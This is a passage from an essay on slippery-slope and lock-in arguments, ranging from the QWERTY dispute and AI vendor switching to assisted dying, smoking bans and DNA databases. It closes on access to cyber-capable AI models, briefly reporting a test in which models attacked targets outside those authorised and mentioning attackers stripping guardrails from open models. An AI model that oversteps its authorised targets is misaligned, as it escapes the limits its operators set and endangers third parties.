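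He thinks increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets. A citizen can't opt out of a law the way an employee with a bad boss can look for another job. Political movements are harder to start than to keep going, and people join the ones they expect others to join. Officials can use their authority to change the rules and gain more of it. Politics has nothing like a price, so it is hard to tell which policy is failing. Rival institutions seldom replace a bad one, politicians care most about the next election, and many procedures are designed to make change difficult.

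Part of his evidence is Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. This shows that large associations can last, but not why, since their members may simply have continued to like them.

### The typewriter dispute

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, whose early typewriter jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production. Its mechanics finished the layout, putting every letter of "type writer" in the top row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

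At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and used an "Ideal" keyboard whose middle row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same keyboard. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

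According to David, QWERTY's dominance was harmful because a better layout was available. August Dvorak patented a different keyboard in 1932, and David reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If so, employers passed up a profitable switch for decades.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected this claim in 1990. They questioned how the Navy had conducted its experiments and whether Dvorak had been involved. They also pointed to a 1956 study for the US government in which typists needed more than 25 days of training on Dvorak's keyboard to regain their old speed. In a later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they separate three claims that people use the same stories to support.

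In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects, but no better path was available. For example, someone parts their hair on the left one morning and does so for life, with no loss. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can and later learn that another option would have been better. They may regret the choice, but given what they knew, they could not have avoided it. In third-degree path dependence, the choice is worse than an alternative that people knew about, or could have known about, and could feasibly have reached.

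Only third-degree path dependence supports the strong claim about lock-in, that people remain stuck in an arrangement they could leave and would be better off leaving. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that evidence for the weaker forms often makes the third seem more plausible than it is. If the costs of switching to the Dvorak keyboard would exceed the benefits, staying with QWERTY is not a mistake.

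They also think that such errors create a chance to make money. In Arthur's example, the owner of the technology that improves faster could pay early adopters to choose it and charge later ones more. Dvorak had a patent, so he had good reason to do this if his keyboard was as good as he believed.

Their own example is the home video recorder. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Betamax's cassette was smaller than the VHS cassette, so it held less video at any given picture quality, though people often say Betamax was the better format. In 1977 RCA began selling a VHS machine that recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. If early leads were as decisive as in Arthur's model, Sony should have won.

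David defended his position in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999) and in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, where he suggests that economists resist path dependence because they have already invested in their own way of thinking. Pierson gives a more useful reply, which is that the profit motive corrects errors much less in institutions than in markets, because a patent can reward the owner of a better machine but nobody can patent a better court or benefits office. He adds that an unavoidable mistake can still have large effects.

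An unavoidable mistake also matters to someone who has yet to take the first step. If a critic has good evidence now that A will end in an inferior arrangement, taking A anyway would be a third-degree error. If nobody can know whether it will, the eventual loss may be just as large, so people have a reason to give up something to keep the choice open.

### What a claim of AI lock-in must show

Someone who warns that a firm or a country will become locked in to AI has to say whether it would be unable to leave one supplier, a type of system, or AI altogether. They also need to show that a better alternative exists, that the cost of moving to it exceeds the gain, and that this cost grows with use, so that taking the first step, A, makes leaving harder. To make the strong claim, they must also show that people could know all this and have some way to coordinate a move.

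Inconvenience alone doesn't lock in a choice. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* reports an early 2026 survey by IBM, which sells AI systems. In the survey, 71 per cent of managers responsible for technology said that changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult. People still make difficult changes, such as moving house, when they have a good enough reason.

### Changing supplier

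The price gap between suppliers can be a very good reason to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. From May to September 2025, a million tokens (pieces of text) cost an average of $1.86 from closed models, which only their developers can run, and $0.23 from open ones. The open models performed about 90 per cent as well, yet closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens.

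*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats this as a sign of switching costs. But changing models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so its customers may instead think the better performance is worth the money.

Suppose moving to an open model takes engineers three months and costs $40,000. A firm that uses a billion tokens a month would save $1,630 a month at these prices and recover the cost in about two years. A firm that uses a hundred billion would recover it in about a week. The heavier user probably has more to test and rewrite, but unless that work grows as fast as its bill, the firms that depend most on AI have the most reason to move. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

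Large customers also try to avoid depending on one supplier. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), JPMorgan built its AI portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, to switch between outside models, and Goldman Sachs designed its assistant to work with models from four developers. Only 11 per cent of teams changed provider in a year, but the share of enterprises using at least three model families rose from 68 to 81 per cent in roughly the same period. A firm with three suppliers can shift work from one to another without "changing provider", so the 11 per cent figure is a poor measure of how stuck firms are.

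Other figures point the same way, though most come from companies with something to sell. Dataiku, whose software lets firms manage several models, says that 55 per cent of chief information officers have switched language models at least once, mainly to save money. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50 to 34 per cent while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 24. Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an academic study of OpenRouter data, found that apps commonly use several models at once and that new models gain most of their users within weeks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people, found that 82.4 per cent had used two or more AI models in six months. Its respondents were unusually interested in technology, and some may have tried a second chatbot without giving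 up the first.

Some evidence points the other way. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz writes in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* that "switching costs are rising", citing the many OpenAI customers who keep older models they adopted early. But it also reports that those models still "work well enough", which sounds more like satisfaction than lock-in.

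A better reason to expect switching to get harder is that AI products now store more about their users. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easier to change supplier, while memory kept on a provider's servers makes it harder. An agent with two years of stored information about how a firm works may be hard to replace even if a rival is cheaper and equally capable.

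How hard the choice is to reverse also depends on how a firm buys AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software with AI can take the code elsewhere, while a firm that buys software with AI built in depends more on the vendor. Regulators seem to have similar concerns. CIO Dive reports that Britain's competition authority is investigating Microsoft's business software, and that the European Commission wants to apply its strictest competition rules to Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, partly because of high switching costs. A firm could find it easy to replace the model behind its AI assistant but nearly impossible to leave the office software that includes the assistant.

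### Changing the type of system

An office in 1905 could easily replace its Remington with another maker's typewriter because the main makers all offered the same keyboard, but switching to a different keyboard was much harder. The same could happen with AI. If every supplier's model accepts the same instructions and connects to the same tools, a firm can change supplier in an afternoon, but moving to a different kind of system would mean replacing all those tools at once. Easy switching between suppliers therefore doesn't show that firms could easily leave the type of system the suppliers share, and the shared standards may even make leaving harder.

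Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) describes a possible precedent. Most commercial power reactors use ordinary "light" water, although Cowan says experts consider the design inferior to others. The US Navy had developed it heavily for submarines, so light water had a long head start when a civilian market appeared. The disadvantages of that choice fell mostly on people who had no part in it.

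For AI, the dependence may start before anyone uses the finished product. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes dependence on a piece of software or a provider's computers from dependence on a way of producing software. An organisation that fits its tests, documents and training to AI coding agents may own all its code and still be unable to change it without such agents. The engineer feared this outcome when her manager proposed letting the agent merge its own fixes.

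Physical investment can have a similar effect. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, treats data centres and supply chains as a source of lock-in because they are costly to change once they exist. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues, more speculatively, that if researchers mostly use AI to work faster within existing theories, those theories become more productive and scientists lose more by abandoning them. That is plausible, but most research was done within existing theories long before AI, so the argument needs evidence that AI has made scientists less willing to leave them.

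Nobody has yet shown that firms are passing over a better type of AI system that is ready to use. Critics of today's models often want systems whose reasoning people can inspect more easily, but until such a system can do the same work, continuing with current models is at most a second-degree problem. The reason to keep developing other designs is that a better one may appear only after switching has become too expensive, as the Dvorak keyboard did, if it was better.

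### Doing without AI

People who warn of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over their work, mainly worry that society won't be able to do without AI at all. Evidence about switching suppliers isn't relevant to that worry, because a hospital that changes its scheduling model every year still depends on having one.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model to the choice between doing a task and delegating it to AI. The payoff from delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus for each other person who delegates. Quality falls as more people delegate, because they miss errors and lose the skill to spot them.

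Suppose the payoff from a task is its quality divided by the effort it takes. Doing the task yourself gives a quality of 0.95 for an effort of 1, so the payoff is 0.95. Delegating takes half the effort and at first gives a quality of 0.90, so the payoff is 1.8. Once a hundred people delegate, quality has fallen to 0.50, but each of them adds 0.01 to the payoff of delegating, which is now 1 + 1 = 2. The results are much worse, yet everyone has more reason to delegate than before. These numbers are invented, and with a smaller bonus or a faster decline in quality, people would go back to doing the work themselves if they still could. The model shows how such a trap could arise, but not that we are in one.

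How hard it is to stop using AI depends largely on how quickly people lose the skills to work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The patients before and after may have differed, so lost skill may not explain the whole drop. But if it explains some of it, centres that switched the AI off would, for a while, find adenomas less often than if they had never used it.

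Firms also lose the ability to go back when the people who did the work leave. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 39 per cent of respondents expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year. A year earlier 32 per cent expected this, but only about half that share now report that it happened. Most firms still employ enough people to do the work another way, although those people can lose skills they don't use.

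Individuals can become dependent on AI too. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people who turn to a chatbot for comfort become less likely to turn to other people, since the chatbot is always available and companies have an incentive to make it flattering. This can be harder to reverse than a firm's dependence on AI, because a lonely person may have no close relationships to return to, whereas a firm can rehire staff.

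People might also lose the ability to see that they should change course. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people and an AI system that influence each other's beliefs, so people mistake their own opinions for new evidence when the AI repeats them. The outcome depends on the product of the number of agents minus one, people's trust in the AI, and the AI's trust in people. With 101 agents and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product is exactly 1. In simulations, the group's beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but the group settled on a false belief in all 15 runs when it was 1.1. Nobody has measured trust between real people and AI systems on the model's scale, so we don't know whether the real product is above or below 1.

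An organization can test whether it could do without AI by continuing to do a small share of its work unaided. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 applications a year, and an official needs an hour to decide one unaided and ten minutes with an AI draft. Deciding one application in twenty unaided would take about 417 extra hours a year, roughly a quarter of one person's job. Officials would keep their skills, and the office would learn how long a return to the old way would take and have unaided decisions to compare with the AI's. If the office dropped the practice in its first busy year, critics of the deployment would have some evidence that it was losing the ability to work without AI.

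## How past slippery-slope predictions turned out

Votes, habits, stretched categories and lock-in can all lead people from A to B. To judge how often they do, we can compare some older slippery-slope warnings with what happened later.

### When a prediction has come true

We can test a warning only if someone gave it before the outcome and specified both the first step, A, and the predicted result, B. "This will end in tyranny" can never be proved wrong, because whoever said it can always ask us to wait longer. Denials are also useful, because if a well-informed official said that A would not lead to B, and B followed, the link was at least not obvious at the time.

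People tend to broaden the predicted outcome afterwards. Suppose opponents of assisted dying predicted that doctors would kill patients who had not asked to die. A rise in the number of patients who do ask may trouble the same opponents, but it doesn't confirm their prediction.

Even if B follows A, something else may have caused both. The legal scholar Lewis (2007) argues in *The Empirical Slippery Slope from Voluntary to Non-Voluntary Euthanasia* that critics of legal euthanasia would have to show that doctors killed more patients without a request after legalisation than before, and that legalisation caused the increase. They would also need a comparison with countries that have not legalised euthanasia, since the practice might be just as common there. The critics Kumar Amarasekara and Mirko Bagaric admit that legalisation may not have raised the Dutch rate, yet still say we know that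 the Dutch arrangement "definitely leads to undesirable consequences".

Famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the warnings that came true. In 1872 Tennessee's highest court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state. It warned that doing so might force Tennessee to accept fathers living with their daughters, and harems at the doors of the capitol. The US Supreme Court struck down all bans on interracial marriage in 1967, and no state has had to accept either. The warning is known today mainly because Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, cites it as one that failed.

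Forgetting can badly distort the record of past warnings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 warnings came true. If writers remember 40 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950, 80 per cent of the warnings in their books will have come true, although the real rate was 5 per cent. The record also lacks warnings that people heeded, because nobody took the first step.

### Assisted dying without a request

A Supreme Court ruling in 1984 in effect freed Dutch doctors to end the lives of patients who asked, and a statute followed in 2002. Opponents predicted that doctors would go on to end the lives of patients who had not asked. In 1990 researchers surveyed Dutch doctors anonymously and found about 1,000 such deaths a year, 0.8 per cent of all deaths.

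That figure influenced courts abroad. In 1993 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on assisted suicide, and Justice John Sopinka cited evidence that involuntary euthanasia was increasing in the Netherlands. The Dutch had run only one national survey by then, which could not show a trend. When they repeated it in 1995 and 2001, the figure was 0.7 per cent both times.

Some of the 1,000 deaths may not belong in the count. According to Lewis, more than half of the patients had earlier discussed euthanasia or expressed a wish for it, and nearly all had only hours or days to live. In 65 per cent of cases the doctor used only morphine or a similar drug, which looks more like pain relief than euthanasia.

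A more basic problem is that nobody surveyed Dutch doctors before 1984. John Keown argues that killing without a request has probably increased since then, because guidelines are harder to police than a ban and official tolerance weakens doctors' inhibitions. Lewis replies that weaker inhibitions should have produced a gradual rise after 1990, which the surveys do not show. Her reply is good but not conclusive, because the whole effect could have come between 1984 and 1990. For the same reason, a steady rate does not prove there was no slope.

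Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either, because each side can choose countries that support its case. Supporters of legalisation cite a 1996 Australian survey, which estimated that doctors ended patients' lives without an explicit request in 3.5 per cent of deaths. That was five times the Dutch figure, though euthanasia was illegal almost everywhere in Australia. But the survey's method exaggerated the rate, and a later British survey that used a similar method found only 0.33 per cent. A European study of 2001 and 2002 found 0.6 per cent in the Netherlands, 0.23 in Sweden and 0.06 in Italy.

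Lewis hoped for better evidence from Belgium, where researchers had surveyed doctors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region, before euthanasia became legal in 2002. They have since repeated the survey. The rate of ending life without an explicit request was 3.2 per cent in 1998 and 1.5 per cent in 2001, and after legalisation it was 1.8 per cent in 2007 and 1.7 per cent in 2013. The rate appears to have nearly halved under the new law if the comparison starts in 1998, but to have risen slightly if it starts in 2001. The biggest change came before the law, so something else must affect the rate a good deal.

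*International changes in end-of-life practices over time* (Chao, Boivin and colleagues, 2016) analysed 22 comparable surveys from 1990 to 2010. According to its model, deaths in the Netherlands from lethal drugs given at the patient's request rose by 0.71 percentage points, while those without a request fell by 0.65. However, deaths after doctors gave opioids that might have shortened life rose by about 15 points, and the surveys did not separate doctors who wanted only to relieve pain from those who also wanted to hasten death. If one in twenty of those extra opioid cases was a killing without a request, the estimated fall in deaths without a request would disappear.

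A related prediction was that assisted dying would fall most heavily on vulnerable people. Battin and her colleagues (2007) checked this with data from Oregon and the Netherlands. They found no heightened risk for the elderly, the poor, the disabled or several other groups, but did find one for people with AIDS.

These figures count against the steady growth that Sopinka described, but they leave open a modest rise in the years before anyone was counting.

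### Assisted dying for more people

A prediction about assisted dying has done better. In 1994 the psychiatrist Herbert Hendin wrote that the Netherlands had extended euthanasia from the terminally ill to the chronically ill, and from physical illness to psychological distress. Others warned that any country that legalised assisted dying would widen it in the same way.

Within five years of legalising assisted dying, Canada extended it to people who were not near death. In 2015 its Supreme Court reversed a 1993 decision that had upheld the ban, and in 2016 Parliament legalised assisted dying for adults whose natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". A Quebec court struck down that condition in 2019, partly because it discriminated against disabled people who were suffering but not dying, and Parliament removed it in 2021. Parliament also planned to extend eligibility to people whose only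 condition was a mental illness, but in 2024 it postponed this until March 2027.

Health Canada counted about 1,000 assisted deaths in 2016 and 15,343 in 2023, which was 4.7 per cent of all deaths. In 2023, 622 people who had an assisted death, about 4 per cent, did not have a foreseeable natural death, and only these cases match the prediction. Most of the growth came from people who would have qualified under the first law.

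Belgium's euthanasia figures are easier to misread. Wels and Hamarat (2025), in *Incidence and Prevalence of Reported Euthanasia Cases in Belgium, 2002 to 2023*, count 236 reported cases in 2003 and 3,423 in 2023. They attribute about a quarter of the increase to demographic change, mostly ageing, and find that growth slowed from about 12 per cent a year before 2016 to about 5 per cent after. A survey of Flemish doctors suggested that they reported only about half of their cases in 2007, so some of the early growth may also have come from better reporting.

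Belgium's 2002 euthanasia law covered unbearable mental suffering and patients who were not dying, even if voters had mostly been thinking of cancer. *Assisted dying from an international perspective and the debate in Germany* presents the country's growing use of euthanasia for psychiatric and non-terminal illness as a sign that the practice is becoming normal, but the original policy already allowed these cases.

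The yearly figures are mixed too. *Trends in assisted dying among patients with psychiatric disorders and dementia* (Wels and Hamarat, 2025) reports that psychiatric cases in Belgium rose from 3 in 2008 to 44 in 2014, fell to 21 in 2020 and reached 48 in 2023. Their share of all cases peaked at 2.3 per cent in 2014. Dementia cases grew faster than other kinds, from 5 in 2008 to 41 in 2023. Belgium widened the law itself in 2014 to include minors with a terminal physical illness, and doctors reported five such cases by the end of 2023.

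Whether a slippery-slope prediction looks right can depend on when someone checks it, as Dutch euthanasia figures show. Catholic Moral Theology's *Euthanasia* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's observation that voluntary euthanasia accounted for 1.7 per cent of Dutch deaths in 2005, exactly as in 1990. Those figures were correct and seemed to refute the slippery-slope argument, but *Incidence of reported cases of euthanasia adjusted for demographic composition* shows that reported cases rose from 1,933 in 2005 to 9,068 in 2023, when they made up 5.4 per cent of deaths. These patients asked to die, so the rise is not evidence of killing without a request. Someone who had predicted in 1990 only that assisted dying would become common would have looked wrong in 2005 but been right by 2023.

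### From cigarette machines to a smoking ban

In 1993 the health commission of Princeton, New Jersey, was restricting cigarette vending machines. Its vice chairwoman, Sandra Starr, told the *New York Times* that there was no "slippery slope" toward a total ban on smoking in public places, because the commission was concerned with minors' access to the machines. In 2000 the same commission banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* pairs the newspaper reports of her statement and the ban.

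Princeton's action on cigarette vending machines probably had little to do with its ban on smoking in restaurants. In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency had classified secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. This gave officials a reason to ban smoking in restaurants that was unrelated to minors buying cigarettes, and California banned it in most restaurants from 1995. Princeton would quite possibly have done the same without acting on the machines.

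A New Jersey court struck down the ban within months because state law did not allow towns to pass such a strict one. In 2006, the state legislature passed its own ban on smoking in most indoor public places.

The series of smoking bans itself, from aeroplanes to offices to bars, is a better candidate for a slope. People who had worked in a smoke-free office could judge for themselves whether they liked it. JOP Blog's *The Slippery Slope* (2025) describes a model of this kind of learning, in which voters who underrate a reform try a moderate version, learn its benefits and then support a bolder one. The model also predicts that opponents who see this coming may back a weakened first version so that voters learn less from it. It shows how such a slide could happen, but the post does not test it on smoking.

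The prediction that Starr rejected came true, but most people now approve of smoke-free restaurants, and few who live with them consider them a disaster.

### Contraception, abortion and marriage

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the US Supreme Court gave married couples a right to use contraceptives. At the hearing, Justice Hugo Black asked whether the argument for such a right would also invalidate abortion laws. Justice Byron White suggested that abortion was "a rather different problem", because it involved killing. In 1972 the Court extended the right to unmarried couples, and in 1973 it relied on both decisions when it recognised a right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, with White dissenting.

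Precedent is unusually easy to trace because judges cite the earlier decisions they rely on. But several states had already relaxed their abortion laws before *Roe*, and polls cited by Volokh show support for abortion rights growing by about 3 points a year between 1965 and 1972. *Griswold* may have affected how the change reached the whole country more than whether it happened. When the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, one of its reasons was White's distinction that abortion, unlike contraception, destroys potential life. That distinction had not prevented *Roe* in 1973.

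In 1989 the *Boston Globe* assured readers that a law against anti-gay discrimination would not put Massachusetts on a slippery slope to gay marriage. In 2003 the state's highest court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, reasoning in part that the legislature, having banned such discrimination, could hardly claim an interest in condemning homosexuality. One of the four justices in the majority relied on the state's Equal Rights Amendment. In the 1970s and 1980s, supporters of such amendments had dismissed as hysterical the idea that the amendments would lead to same-sex marriage.

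The same first step had much less effect in Kentucky. In 1994 a Louisville newspaper called it "arrant nonsense" to claim that a hate-crime law would lead people to accept gay marriage. Kentucky passed such a law in 1998, and in 2004 its voters banned same-sex marriage by about three to one. In 2015 the US Supreme Court required every state to allow it, including states that had never passed a gay-rights law. The 1989 law may therefore have brought same-sex marriage to Massachusetts about a decade earlier, but it would have arrived there anyway unless the early state decisions helped to bring about the Supreme Court's ruling. They may have, since they let other Americans see that little else changed.

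Opponents of same-sex marriage, such as the writer Stanley Kurtz in 2003, predicted that it would lead to polygamy. Volokh argued in 2005 that the outcome depended on which principle people accepted along with same-sex marriage. They might extend marriage to three people if they thought that everyone had a right to marry whomever they chose, but they would not if they thought that marriages between two people were good for society. He expected politics to prevent legal polygamy either way.

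More than twenty years after the first same-sex weddings in Massachusetts, no state recognises polygamous marriages. The share of Americans who told Gallup that polygamy was morally acceptable rose from 7 per cent in 2003 to 20 per cent in 2020. Utah reduced the penalty for polygamy between consenting adults in 2020, but its legislators mainly wanted victims of abuse in polygamous communities to feel safer going to the police. Massachusetts took fourteen years to get from its discrimination law to same-sex marriage, so it is too early to rule out Kurtz's prediction.

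### Embryos after fourteen days

Britain has not so far moved towards longer and longer periods of embryo research, the slippery slope that Williams used as an example. Parliament widened the purposes for which scientists could use embryos in 2001 and again in 2008, but it did not change the fourteen-day limit of 1990 for more than three decades.

The 14-day limit on embryo research held partly because, until 2016, scientists could not keep human embryos alive in a dish for much more than a week. That year, two teams reached twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule. Within five years the International Society for Stem Cell Research had dropped its blanket opposition to longer experiments, and in late 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days. An arbitrary limit can last a long time when crossing it would bring no benefit, so the first 26 years are weak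 evidence of this limit's strength.

### Police DNA records

England and Wales set up a national DNA database in 1995. Police could take samples from people charged with an offence but had to destroy the samples if the person was not convicted. In 2001 Parliament let the police keep the records of people who were acquitted, and from 2004 they could take samples on arrest. The database soon held profiles from more than four million people, many of whom had never been convicted.

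Each step was useful to the police, who could point to murders and rapes that the larger database had helped solve. Storing another profile cost little, and the people harmed were scattered and mostly unaware of it. Privacy campaigners call this "function creep". Many of their warnings came after the first extension had passed, so the case is better evidence about how slides happen than about how well people forecast them.

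Two people from Sheffield, one of whom was arrested at age eleven, took the British government to the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled unanimously in 2008 that keeping the DNA records of unconvicted people indefinitely violated their right to private life. A 2012 law limited the practice, and officials deleted about 1.7 million DNA profiles. The appeal judge Stephen Sedley supported a database of the whole population in 2007, but it was never created.

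### The cases side by side

| First step (A) | Endpoint (B) | Who warned or denied | What happened | Likely mechanism | Do people now think B is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia on request, Netherlands 1984 and Belgium 2002 | Doctors end lives without a request | Keown and others warned | Dutch rate steady at 0.7–0.8% of deaths, 1990–2001; no clear rise in Belgium | None shown | Mostly yes |
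| Assisted dying for people near death, Canada 2016 | Assisted dying for people who are not dying | Hendin and others warned, citing the Netherlands | Parliament widened the law in 2021 | Equality claim in court | Disputed |
| Limits on cigarette machines, Princeton 1993 | Ban on smoking in public places | Local official denied | Town ban in 2000, struck down; state ban in 2006 | Probably new health evidence, not A | Mostly no |
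| Right to contraception, United States 1965 | Right to abortion | Black raised it; White doubted it | Right recognised in 1973, removed in 2022 | Precedent, changing attitudes | Disputed |
| Gay-rights law, Massachusetts 1989 | Same-sex marriage | Opponents warned; *Boston Globe* denied | Court required it in 2003 | Precedent, changing attitudes | Mostly no |
| Same-sex marriage, Massachusetts 2004 | Polygamous marriage | Kurtz warned | No state recognises it | Some change in attitudes | Mostly yes |
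| Embryo research up to 14 days, Britain 1990 | Longer and longer periods | Critics of the research warned | Limit held for over 30 years; regulator backed 28 days in 2024 | New techniques since 2016 | Disputed |
| DNA records of people charged, England and Wales 1995 | Permanent records of unconvicted people | Privacy campaigners warned | Happened from 2001; mostly reversed after 2012 | Low cost, police demand | Mostly yes |

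### What the slides had in common

Organised support for B is the best guide to whether A will lead to B. Gay-rights groups wanted marriage, health campaigners wanted smoke-free restaurants, and the police wanted a larger database. Hardly anyone campaigned for doctors to kill patients without asking, or for fathers to marry their daughters. Polygamists want recognition, but they are few and unpopular. Before 2016, even embryologists had little to gain from a longer time limit on embryo research. The test is partly circular, since campaigners also choose causes they think they can win. But someone deciding about A can apply it in advance by asking who already wants B and how much influence they have.

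A clear line protected A less reliably than one might expect. The limit to "married couples" lasted seven years, while the equally clear limit to "two people" has held. It seems to matter more whether those just outside the line could complain that it was unfair to them. The 1972 ruling on contraceptives held that the law had to treat married and unmarried people alike, and disabled Canadians went to court and won, but an embryo past the fourteen-day limit cannot bring a case. Unfairness can also move a line back, as it did for the two people from Sheffield.

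Another advantage of clear lines is that everyone can see when someone crosses them. Parliament had to vote to let police keep the DNA of unconvicted people, which gave opponents a specific law to challenge. If the police had instead been slow to destroy samples, the same records might have built up with no decision for a court to review.

Being able to reverse a policy didn't prevent slides, but it limited the damage. Officials could delete 1.7 million DNA profiles in a few months because the government held them all in one place. A later court could overrule *Roe*. In 1997 the Australian parliament overturned the Northern Territory's euthanasia law less than a year after it took effect. Some reversals would be much harder, such as dissolving existing marriages, and no change in the law can bring back a patient who has died.

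Among the cases where the predicted outcome happened, only the DNA records now look plainly like a mistake. In the others, many people came to approve of the outcome or still argue about it. This may be partly because people learned something from the steps in between, and partly because they got used to the result. The pattern also reflects the sample, because slippery-slope arguments are popular in disputes where people already disagree about the outcome.

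### How little the sample can show

B happened in five of the eight rows. If these were a random sample of all slope warnings, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 91 per cent. The sample is not random, though, because most of the cases had already been picked out by writers on slippery slopes, several because they make a good story. All come from rich democracies with independent courts, and nearly all concern sex, death or the police. The table is therefore compatible even with the rate of 1 in 20 in the invented example above.

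Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of how slippery-slope predictions turned out. In 2003, Rizzo and Whitman described the scholarly literature on slippery slopes as "not extensive", and most later publications are about how the arguments work or whom they persuade. Chao and colleagues' review is systematic, but it covers one subject and was not designed to test a prediction.

Such a count would be feasible. Researchers could take every slope warning from one parliament's debates in, say, the 1980s, and keep those where the first step passed. Before looking at the outcomes, they would define B for each case and allow thirty years for it to happen. They would then check whether B happened, and whether it happened as often in similar countries that had refused A. The comparison with other countries matters most, because without it Princeton's vending machines would count as a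 successful slippery-slope prediction.

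## Whether wider access leads to uncontrolled access

In the historical cases, slides mostly happened where organised groups already wanted the endpoint and people just outside a limit could complain that it was unfair to them. Both conditions apply to AI models. Many businesses and researchers want open weights, and people excluded from a developer's best model often object.

The access claim is that letting a few people use a capable model (A) leads, through further widening, to a dangerous model that anyone can run and nobody can recall (B). Critics who worry about weapons add a last step, in which somebody uses the model for mass harm. Each link has its own driver:

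1. A developer that has let a few testers use a model opens it to paying customers, because it needs the revenue.
2. It opens the model to the general public, because rivals are doing so and people who are left out demand equal treatment.
3. It publishes the weights, because rivals have published theirs.
4. Somebody who intends mass harm downloads the weights, strips out the safeguards and uses the model.

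Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. A model that can find security flaws in software helps both people who fix them and people who exploit them, so in 2026 several developers restricted their strongest models.

### Vetted customers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build working attacks on software by itself. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) explains that the company withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected defenders use it. A week later, OpenAI launched its first security model, open only to approved applicants.

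Access soon widened. In June OpenAI made its security model more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that the model now beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. In August OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers and gave the higher one a stronger model, according to Moon's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (2026). On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in that tier. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that the rest of the tier will get it within weeks and that all customers in the tier can now use the previous model.

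Demands for equal treatment are also easy to find. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports security researchers' complaints that the limits on Daybreak's defensive tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the guardrails removed.

OpenAI added safeguards as it widened access. It trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. In a test full of tempting but forbidden targets, the model went outside its authorised targets in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI ran this test itself, and it measured only how well the model obeys a customer. To guard against dishonest customers, OpenAI relies on vetting, monitoring and a rule that requests must come from approved networks.

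Wider access has not led to uncontrolled access so far. OpenAI gave its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating at launch in September, and has limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group. It is now extending early access to more organisations and individual researchers. Google also gave vetted defenders first use of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Anthropic has rebuilt its access programme around three tiers. The approved group keeps growing, but all three companies still require approval. This evidence covers only a few months, though, and pressure from excluded researchers will probably increase.

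Suppose that one person in a million would use a dangerous model for mass murder. Even without vetting, a group of 5,000 approved customers would have about a 1 in 200 chance of including such a person. Ten million members of the public would include about ten such people. Widening access to an approved group of this size therefore adds much less risk than abolishing approval.

### Who publishes weights

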